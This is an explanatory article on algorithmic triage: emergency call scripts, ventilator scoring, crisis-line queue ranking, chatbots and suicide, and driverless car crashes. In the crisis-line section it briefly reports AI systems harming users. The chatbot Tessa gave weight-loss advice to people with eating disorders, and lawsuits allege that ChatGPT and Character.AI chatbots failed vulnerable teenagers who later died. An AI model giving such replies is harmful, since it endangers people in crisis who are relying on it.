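The misunderstanding was decisive because, according to the regulator, the Care Quality Commission (2026), an asthma patient who was fighting for breath needed two further positive answers to reach Category 1, one of them about deathly colour. NHS England had added guidance on recognising colour changes in darker skin in 2020, and training followed in 2021, but neither helped in this case. Since June 2025 one further positive answer has been enough, so such a patient who is also confused, agitated or drowsy reaches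 Category 1 whatever the answer about colour. The change also puts more patients into Category 1, where they compete for the same ambulances.

According to Lee's report, the people responsible for the script rejected a recommendation to reword the question. The ambulance service told the Commission that they later accepted its request to drop the colour requirement. The accounts are compatible because the question's wording and the colour requirement are separate.

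Another coroner's report, reproduced in InquestIQ's *Theo Tuikubulau*, warned that England's two scripts for emergency calls were likely to produce different ambulance responses to the same breathing problems.

### Sorting patients at the hospital door

Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a flowchart with five levels. A patient who needs an immediate life-saving intervention is level 1. A patient who is at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resources, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs, the patient will need. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Dangerous vital signs can move a level 3 patient up to level 2. Levels 3 to 5 therefore reflect the resources a patient is expected to need, which are only loosely related to how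 much danger the patient is in.

Nurses using the index make many errors, mostly by rating patients as more urgent than they are. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (Sax and colleagues, 2023) compared nurses' ratings from 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian departments with the care that patients went on to need. Nurses had rated 3.3% of patients too low and 28.9% too high. They recognised only 66% of the patients with the most serious illnesses.

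Machine-learning tools are meant to improve on this by predicting outcomes directly. A typical one uses the patient's age, vital signs, main complaint and medical history to estimate the probability of intensive care, emergency surgery or admission. It then suggests a triage level, which the nurse can accept or change. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared three American departments before and after they introduced such a tool. Nurses became better at identifying patients who later needed critical care, and patients moved through the departments faster. Some of this improvement could be due to other changes over the same period. Better ranking also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, as was the case with the sepsis alarms, and there is much less evidence on deaths than on accuracy.

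### Points for a ventilator

When hospitals expected to run out of ventilators in 2020, many American states and hospital groups already had "crisis standards of care" or wrote them quickly. Most relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores the failure of each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a total of up to 24. Intensive care specialists designed it in the 1990s to describe how ill groups of patients were, though patients with higher totals are also more likely to die.

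An influential model policy from the University of Pittsburgh converted the total into 1 point (SOFA below 6), 2 points (6 to 8), 3 points (9 to 11) or 4 points (12 and over). Its early version added 2 points for a major illness likely to shorten the patient's life substantially, or 4 if death was likely within a year. Patients with 1 to 3 points came first, then those with 4 or 5, then the rest. Here are two invented patients who need the same ventilator:

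| | Patient A | Patient B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lungs (blood oxygen relative to oxygen supplied) | 150: 3 points | 150: 3 points |
| Circulation (mean blood pressure, mmHg) | 65: 1 | 65: 1 |
| Consciousness (Glasgow Coma Scale, maximum 15) | 14: 1 | 14: 1 |
| Clotting (platelets, thousands per microlitre) | 180: 0 | 180: 0 |
| Liver (bilirubin, mg/dL) | 0.8: 0 | 0.8: 0 |
| Kidneys (creatinine, mg/dL) | 1.1: 0 | 2.1: 2 |
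| SOFA total | 5 | 7 |
| Priority points for SOFA | 1 | 2 |
| Priority points for long-term illness | 0 | 2 |
| Total (lower goes first) | 1 | 4 |

Patient A gets the ventilator. The only difference between the two is B's chronic kidney disease, which counts against B twice, once through the creatinine level and again as a long-term illness. B may have had that creatinine level for years, but it adds SOFA points as if it were a sign of the present emergency.

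This can put Black patients at a disadvantage, because kidney disease is more common among Black Americans and their creatinine levels are higher on average. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* (Tolchin et al., 2021) found that Black patients in a Connecticut hospital group were more likely than white patients to have a high SOFA score, but no more likely to die in hospital. *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana et al., 2021) found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. Ranking patients by SOFA would therefore have given some Black patients lower priority than their actual chances of survival warranted.

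The score also predicted death poorly in patients with COVID-19, the disease that had prompted its use. Raschke and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score*, tested the score on 675 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia just before they went on a ventilator. Its AUC for predicting death was 0.59, compared with 0.66 for age alone. But ranking patients by age would have raised its own legal and moral objections.

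Disability groups complained to the civil rights office of the US health department. In April 2020 the office announced that Alabama had withdrawn a 2010 plan that described people with severe intellectual disability as unlikely candidates for a ventilator. Tennessee later agreed to let hospitals adjust the score for patients whose disability raised it, for example because they could not speak and so lost points on the coma scale. In its revised plan, Tennessee also told hospitals not to reassign a ventilator that a patient had brought from home. Other plans reduced the points for long-term illness, and the Pittsburgh group proposed a correction in favour of patients from deprived neighbourhoods. American hospitals seem very rarely to have refused anyone a ventilator on the basis of a score.

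### Germany and the ventilator already in use

Germany had no triage law when the pandemic began, and doctors relied on recommendations from their professional associations. Nine people, most of them with physical impairments, brought a constitutional complaint. They feared that doctors would read their impairments as additional illnesses or signs of frailty, and so rate their prospects as worse. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (December 2021) upheld the complaint of eight of them. The court held that the legislature had violated the constitution by doing nothing to protect disabled people in triage, but let the legislature decide how to protect them.

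Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarises the law that followed in December 2022, section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival and could not use disability, age or frailty as criteria. In general, two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree. The law also banned *ex-post triage*, taking treatment away from one patient to give it to another. Under New York's guidelines, by contrast, staff were to repeat the SOFA assessment after 48 and 120 hours and could remove the ventilator from a patient who wasn't improving.

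The ban reflects a distinction in German criminal law. If two patients arrive and one ventilator is free, the doctor has a duty to rescue each but can rescue only one, so failing to treat the other is not unlawful. But disconnecting a patient who still needs the ventilator and wants to live is an act of killing, and the duty to rescue a newcomer doesn't justify it. The German Ethics Council took this view in March 2020, although it thought the law could be lenient with a doctor who made such a decision conscientiously.

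Many intensive care doctors reject the distinction between withholding a ventilator and withdrawing one, since either way a patient dies for lack of a machine. Under the ban on reassigning ventilators, a patient with a 10% chance of survival who came on Monday keeps the ventilator even if a patient with an 80% chance needs it on Tuesday. Doctors might also hesitate to start ventilation in doubtful cases if they can't stop it later. But the ban gives patients security once treatment has begun, which matters most to disabled people who expect to score badly in every new comparison.

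Doctors supported by the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union, challenged section 5c, and the Constitutional Court declared it void in an order published on November 4, 2025. The court held that the law restricted doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the federal legislature had no power to regulate triage, which falls to the states. Two of the eight justices dissented. *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025), an article on the German constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, criticised the court for first faulting the federal legislature for failing to act and then ruling that it had no power to do so.

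The court did not examine whether the ban on reassigning ventilators was justified in substance, as the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, has stressed. The 2021 duty to protect disabled people still applies, and each of the 16 states could write its own version of section 5c. Until they do, German doctors have no triage statute to follow and still risk prosecution for homicide if they reassign a ventilator.

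## Crisis lines: who is answered first, and by whom

People thinking of suicide can call, text or chat with trained counsellors on a crisis line for free. At busy hours, more people write than the counsellors can answer at once. Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit founded in 2013, uses an algorithm to decide whom to answer first, and a volunteer then holds the conversation. Many people in distress write instead to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, where an algorithm generates the replies.

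### From the first messages to a place in the queue

At first, Crisis Text Line ranked people using a list of 50 words, including "die" and "suicide", that staff had chosen mostly by instinct. If a person's opening messages contained any of these words, the software moved that person to the top of the queue. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that the software flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed", for example, but missed a message from someone walking towards a bridge.

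The organisation then trained a model on its own records. Counsellors fill in a survey after each conversation, and their risk ratings served as the training labels. Imminent risk meant that the texter wanted to die, had a specific plan and the means to carry it out, and intended to act within 24 hours. (*Text Psychometrics*, a study of the same service's data, gives 48 hours.)

The developers split the opening messages into words and short phrases, then measured how closely each was associated with a high-risk rating. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of the ratio between the rate of high risk among texters who use a phrase and the rate among all texters. If 20% of those who use a phrase are at high risk, compared with 2% of all texters, the phrase scores log₂(10), or about 3.3. A phrase unrelated to risk scores 0, and one more typical of low-risk texters scores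 below 0.

By the end of 2017 a group of neural networks had replaced this model. According to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, the new system identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, and the service could reach 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. The system still used only the opening messages, of which there were three according to Caring Magazine.

Counsellors can't override the ranking. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using Data to Help People in Distress Get Help Faster* reports that they no longer see the queue. They press a button, and the system connects them to the texter it ranks as most urgent. From then on, people make the decisions. The counsellor asks about suicidal thoughts, plans, means and timing, and brings in a supervisor if the risk is high. The supervisor may call the emergency services if the texter is in immediate danger and can't agree on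 a way to stay safe.

The algorithm therefore controls only how long a texter waits, but the wait can matter a lot. On December 1, 2017, a viral Instagram post brought record numbers of texters, one of whom had already taken an overdose. The model put this person first, a counsellor replied within 20 seconds, and emergency services found them within the hour.

### What 90.2% accuracy hides

Crisis Text Line tested the phrase model on more than 45,000 new conversations and reported an accuracy of 90.2%, with 52% fewer false alarms and a 13% lower miss rate than the word list. Accuracy is the share of all texters whom a model classifies correctly, and it says little when severe cases are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 texters are at imminent risk:

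| | Model A | Model B | No flags at all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At-risk texters flagged | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| At-risk texters missed | 2 | 15 | 20 |
| False alarms | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 90.2% | 90.2% | 98% |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but B misses most of the people the queue is meant to help. A system that never flags anyone would be more accurate than either. The 2% in this example is realistic, since about 2% of conversations at a similar service in Utah ended in an emergency referral.

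The two improvements are also hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't give the word list's error rates. If the list missed 40 of every 100 people at imminent risk, a 13% reduction would still leave about 35 missed. The later 86% figure is more useful because it is a sensitivity, though it comes without the share of flags that were correct.

The labels also leave out people who gave up before reaching a counsellor, because counsellors supplied the ratings. After the model went live, conversations it had flagged were nine times as likely as others to end with a call to the emergency services, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. This is good evidence that the ranking identifies people in danger, but the ranking may have contributed to the difference, because flagged texters reach a counsellor sooner, while the danger is still acute.

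Jonah Sharkey, a volunteer interviewed by Experience Magazine, found that the people closest to ending their lives often write the fewest words, which gives any model little text to assess.

### Compared with answering in order of arrival

Crisis lines have traditionally answered people in the order they arrive. Suppose twelve people are waiting, one counsellor becomes free each minute, and the last person in line is at imminent risk. In order of arrival, this person waits twelve minutes. If an algorithm moves the person to the front, the wait is one minute and the other eleven people each wait a minute longer, so the total waiting time is the same. The case for ranking is that eleven minutes matter far more to someone about to attempt suicide than one extra minute does to each of the others.

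If the algorithm misses the person in danger, ranking makes them wait longer, because everyone it flags afterwards also goes ahead of them. With three such arrivals, the wait grows from twelve minutes to fifteen. These errors are hard to notice because people who give up waiting rarely explain why.

Crisis Text Line's model cut the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3, according to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023). A quarter of these texters had waited more than 35 minutes, a threshold that fell to 11 minutes.

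Quebec's suicide prevention service ranks people by asking about their risk instead of guessing it from their words. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* describes how the service's website asks people at risk whether they are planning an attempt in the coming minutes or hours. Anyone who answers yes goes straight into the queue with a priority rating. The others fill in a short questionnaire on suicidal thoughts. A direct question is easier to understand and check than a language model, but it depends on people answering truthfully.

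Texters have little say in the order in which they reach a counsellor. Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2026) discloses that automated processes may set that order and treats starting a conversation as agreement, though few people in a crisis will read the policy first.

### Studies of similar models

Researchers have tested comparable models at other services. The best-known result comes from Cerebral, an American company that provides online mental health care. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that a model there had cut response times from over 10 hours to 10 minutes. In the study itself, Swaminathan and colleagues, of Cerebral, Stanford University and elsewhere, report an average of over 9 hours before the model and daily medians of 8 to 13 minutes after.

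Cerebral's patients can message their care team about anything, including prescriptions and appointments. Every ten minutes a program collected the new messages and kept only those containing at least one of 275 words and phrases typical of a crisis. A regression model scored these messages, and the program posted the likely crises to a team of specialists, who checked each one. In October 2022 patients sent 102,471 messages, of which 0.55% were true crises. The system caught about 98% of these crises, and 66% of the messages it flagged were true crises.

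The team set the threshold by asking six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. They settled on 20. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a message is worth flagging when 20 times the probability of a crisis exceeds the probability of no crisis, which is true above 1/21, or 4.8%. In practice the team used a lower threshold of 1%.

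Waiting time fell, but much of the gain may come from sending urgent messages to a dedicated crisis team, which a cruder filter could also have done. Before the change, those messages sat among routine ones until someone on the care team read them. The researchers also compared an average for chat messages with a median for flagged ones. A few very long waits can raise an average a lot, which could make the fall look larger than it was. They didn't measure whether fewer patients attempted suicide.

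Two studies of crisis services had a harder task, because many people who contact these services are in serious distress. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* (Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues, 2023) used 5,992 conversations from SafeUT, a service for Utah and parts of its neighbouring states. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) used 3,309 chats between the Israeli service Sahar and people who had suicidal thoughts, to try to identify the 312 in which volunteers had called in the police or child protection.

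| | Cerebral | SafeUT | Sahar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the model used | single messages | whole conversations | whole chats |
| Share of serious cases | 0.55% | 14.7% | 9.4% |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Serious cases caught | 98% | 62% | 49% |
| Share of flags that were right | 66% | 60% | 47% |

It is much easier to tell a suicidal message from a question about an appointment than to predict which of many suicidal people will make an attempt tonight. The SafeUT and Sahar models also had the whole conversation, whereas a ranking algorithm has only the opening messages.

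Some of the apparent errors by the models may be mistakes by the counsellors. Four reviewers reread the 32 SafeUT conversations in which the model had missed a higher risk rating, and judged nearly half to be low-risk. At Sahar, psychologists who reread 600 chats agreed with the volunteers well but far from perfectly (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

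A classifier for the German youth service krisenchat had a better result. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025) used it to sort 1,348 past sessions into no suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts, and plans or attempts, with an average AUC of 0.89 and an accuracy of 79%. They enlarged the rarer groups in their test data by repeating cases, so the accuracy would probably differ in a real queue. None of these studies randomly assigned people to a ranked or an unranked queue, so the effect of ranking on suicides is unknown.

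### AI at the 988 Lifeline

Americans can call or text 988 to reach the national Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of more than 200 independent centres. The Lifeline received about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats between July 2022 and September 2025, according to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
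| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2022 | 245,905 | 33,279 | 75,441 |
| September 2025 | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |
| Average wait (range of monthly figures) | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |
| Answered by a local centre, September 2025 | 83% | 43% | 39% |

The network mainly sorts people by location and language. An unanswered call goes to a national backup centre after two minutes, and a text or chat after five. Requests for Spanish have no such limit, because the backup centres work only in English.

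A second audit, GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (August 2026), counted 7.4 million contacts in the 2025 fiscal year, 23% more than the year before. The federal office that coordinates the Lifeline shrank from 24 staff to 18 during that year. Nobody knows how the number of counsellors changed, because the centres employ their own. Psychiatric News' *988 call centers report staffing recruitment challenges*, on a May 2026 study, reports serious staffing and recruitment problems at the great majority of centres.

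The known uses of AI at 988 centres are behind the scenes, though rising demand and scarce staff make it an obvious way to save time. WKBW's *A multi-year project looks at how AI can help* describes a trial, with $2.1 million of federal money, at Protocall, a company that answers 988 calls. Software from the firm Lyssn reviews recordings to check whether the counsellor asked about suicidal thoughts and past attempts and showed empathy. The software doesn't affect the call, and callers don't know about it.

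New staff at Centerstone, another operator, practise on simulated conversations from the company ReflexAI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Inside Centerstone's strategy to manage high-acuity 988 calls*. Centerstone also uses AI to monitor call quality. AI could also help counsellors write their notes, but there is little public information on whether 988 centres use it for this.

No 988 centre is publicly known to let AI answer callers. The network's administrator, Vibrant Emotional Health (2026), describes connecting nearly 25 million people to trained crisis counsellors. But the centres are independent, and no full survey of them exists. Crawford, Earle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector*, say the extent of AI use at crisis lines is unknown. They are reviewing 3,380 publications to find out and expect results by winter 2027. They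 also cite research in which people on crisis chats often asked whether they were talking to a human or a robot, and callers feared that AI would replace the human.

### Two reversals

Criticism has forced Crisis Text Line to change how it shares data, but not how it ranks texters. It had shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a for-profit company it had created to sell customer service software. After Politico reported this in January 2022, critics objected that people in crisis had not meaningfully agreed to it. Within days, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data (Hagerty, *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*).

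The organisation's current privacy policy still allows it to share anonymised data with third parties for any reason and keep that data indefinitely. Texters can ask Crisis Text Line to delete their conversations by sending the word "DELETE", but it can't take back anonymised data it has already shared. This is a dilemma, because a model that finds people in danger needs records of earlier people in danger. Using those records to improve the queue helps people like those who wrote them, but using them to improve a company's sales software doesn't.

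The second reversal concerned Tessa, a chatbot that researchers had built to deliver a scripted prevention programme. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, decided to close its helpline and direct people to Tessa. Users then reported that Tessa was giving weight-loss advice, which is dangerous for people with eating disorders, and the charity took it down. In a statement quoted by WKBW, the charity blamed the company that hosted Tessa for adding generative AI, which composes its own replies, without telling the charity or the researchers. If that is right, the researchers' tests of the script no longer applied to the program people were using.

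### General chatbots

Fewer than one in five people in crisis use the 988 Lifeline, according to *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026). Some of the rest turn to chatbots that were not designed for the purpose. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week, based on the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported that month. The Lifeline received about 670,000 contacts in all of September 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a Lifeline contact may be about any kind of distress, but they show how much of this work chatbots already do.

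OpenAI also reported that, in a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, its new model gave the desired kind of reply 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company designed the test and defined the desired reply. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were acceptable.

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, independently tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by asking each chatbot 30 questions about suicide, 100 times per question. Clinicians had first rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions rated riskiest, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those rated least risky. For questions in between, the chatbots did not reliably distinguish higher risk from lower risk. The test used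 single questions and did not cover long conversations, in which OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable.

The best-known lawsuits centre on long conversations with chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that the company's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that nobody had stepped in. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. If the allegation is true, the software detected the risk, as Crisis Text Line's model does, but there was no counsellor to respond.

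An earlier case concerned Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed a close attachment to one of the chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

In 2026 OpenAI introduced a ChatGPT feature that lets users name a trusted person for the chatbot to contact if they seem to be at risk of suicide. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that setting it up may be difficult for someone in crisis. Users have to choose the feature in advance, as patients do with an implanted defibrillator, but no doctor prompts them to decide.

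American states have responded with two kinds of law. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists there may use AI for administrative work but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or detect their mental state. New York and California instead regulate companion chatbots, which are designed to maintain a personal relationship with the user. Both states require operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to make clear that the user is not talking to a human. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026.

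A ban on AI therapy is easier to enforce against a company that advertises therapy than against a general chatbot whose users start talking about suicide on their own. The duty to detect and refer fits general chatbots better, but its value depends on how well detection works, and the laws set no minimum sensitivity. Common standards may instead come from the child safety organisation Common Sense Media, which is writing some for young people's use of AI with Crisis Text Line's help, including how products should respond to self-harm. Crisis Text Line (2026) expects them in late 2026 or early 2027. From July 2027, California will also require companion chatbot operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

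## How driverless cars behave before and after a collision

A driverless car brakes, steers or carries on without human approval, much as an implanted defibrillator delivers a shock. But unlike the defibrillator's patient, who agreed to its settings beforehand, a pedestrian has not agreed to how the car behaves. Engineers use "Level 4" for cars that do all the driving themselves within set conditions, such as a particular city or kind of weather. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest Level 4 service in the United States.

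### From sensors to brakes

The car's software repeats the same loop many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, scan the surroundings. The software groups the readings into objects and classifies each one, for example as a vehicle, cyclist, pedestrian or unknown. It predicts where each object will go over the next few seconds. Then it generates many possible paths for the car, gives each a penalty score and picks the one with the lowest score. The car follows the first fraction of a second of that path before the loop starts again with new data.

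The cost is typically a weighted sum. Suppose a car approaches a person standing at the kerb, and its engineers have set the cost of a collision at 1,000 points:

| | Keep speed | Slow down | Brake hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted chance of hitting the person | 2% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Expected collision cost | 20 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Discomfort | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Delay | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 11.5 |

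The car slows down. If the software mistakes the person for a parked motorbike, the predicted chance of a collision at constant speed might fall to 0.1%. Keeping speed would then carry a penalty of 1 point, less than the 3 points for the discomfort and delay of slowing down, so the car would keep its speed. A classification error can therefore stop a car from braking even when its sensors have clearly detected the person.

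Newer systems train neural networks to do several of these steps at once, so engineers no longer write every cost by hand. (Whether the costs should ever differ between possible victims is a separate dispute.)

### A formula for a safe distance

Some developers add fixed safety rules that no saving in time or comfort can outweigh. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the Israeli company Mobileye published in 2017. It gives the smallest safe gap, d, between a car and the one in front:

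d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed and t is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate a during the response time and then brakes at only b, the least it is sure to apply, while the front car brakes at its maximum rate B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

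If two cars are both travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), and t is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s², the gap has to be 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. With a response time of 1.5 seconds, which is more typical of a human driver, it would be 73 metres. For a stationary obstacle the last term is zero, and a car with the 0.5-second response time needs about 65 metres.

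The required distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car is sure to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls from 40 metres to 22. A company that wants its cars to keep up with traffic has a reason to assume the harder braking, but a car may not brake that hard on a wet road.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The car was travelling at 45 mph with a human operator behind the wheel. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was roughly 105 metres away. By the formula above, it needed about 65 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle.

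But the software kept switching its classification of Herzberg between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each change removed her earlier positions from the path prediction, so the software treated her as if she had just appeared and often predicted that she would stay where she was. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The car tracked her until the crash without slowing down for her.

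The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. To guard against false alarms, Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, so that the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. By then hard braking could not prevent it, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

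The classification errors led to the collision, but the braking rule determined its severity. By a rough calculation, if the car had started to brake at 7 m/s², which is hard but well within its ability, 0.3 seconds after it recognised the danger, it would have hit her at about 22 mph, a speed that most pedestrians survive. Uber's rule did not allow braking that would only make a collision less severe. The NTSB concluded that this part of the design had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

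Uber adopted the rule because a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag will get hit from behind. Its engineers had to trade false alarms against missed cases, as a hospital does when it sets the threshold of a sepsis alarm. They relied on the operator to deal with the cases that the software missed. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and didn't look up until about 1 second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

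Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during tests and, according to Fortune (2019), less than five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Supervisors could have watched recordings of the operators at work but rarely did. A human was formally on the loop, but watching a car that nearly always drives well is dull, and the NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation.

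Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Herzberg was then about 75 metres away, which is consistent with the formula.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The Tempe car failed before the impact, whereas a driverless car in San Francisco did its worst damage afterwards. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman pinned between its wheels. It dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

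The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the technical causes, identified three errors. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and got the car's position wrong. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

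A rule to pull over makes sense after a minor side impact, because a stopped car blocks traffic and other drivers may run into it. The weakness was that the car moved whenever its software calculated a high enough probability that the crash was minor. Even a small chance that someone is under the car should keep it still, because moving by mistake can kill that person, while staying put by mistake delays other drivers by some minutes. The software had detected a person in front of the car just before the impact, so a rule to stay put until that person was accounted for would have prevented the dragging. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars to change how they responded to such collisions.

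Cruise's handling of the regulators did as much harm to the company as the crash. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and filed the firm's report with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. Those who gave the briefings didn't mention the dragging because they planned to play the full video, which showed it. Internet problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video clearly. The law firm interviewed no regulators and could not establish which video the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had seen.

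The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because it believed the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise then dismissed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24% (Koopman, 2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Waymo's safety record

Single crashes show how a design can fail but not how often. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Its published figures compare crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas:

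| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or human-driven car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

These rates correspond to about 183 injury crashes for Waymo and about 1,024 for human drivers over the whole distance. The percentage difference was greatest in single-vehicle crashes (2 injury crashes instead of 72), followed by crashes at intersections (15 instead of 404) and with pedestrians (7 instead of 93). It was smallest in rear-end crashes between vehicles (88 instead of 169), since a driverless car can do less to avoid being hit from behind. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

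The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that the company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The figures for human drivers come from police records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the human figures toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes. It also counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles, which is the fair rate to compare with a single Waymo's.

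About 32% of injury crashes between human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction to the human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments.

### What independent researchers found

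The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, describing 977 separate incidents. They read the accounts of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This avoids guessing how many human crashes go unreported, but it depends on the researchers' judgment. Counting the doubtful cases as crashes, they found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

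Their results on injuries are close to Waymo's, although the rates behind them are very different:

| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's driverless miles | 271 million | 50 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | −82% | −81% |

Waymo counts every alleged injury and adjusts the human rate upwards, while the IIHS counts only crashes that would normally be reported to the police, for both Waymo and human drivers. These different methods give the same answer, which is good evidence that Waymo's advantage is real. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

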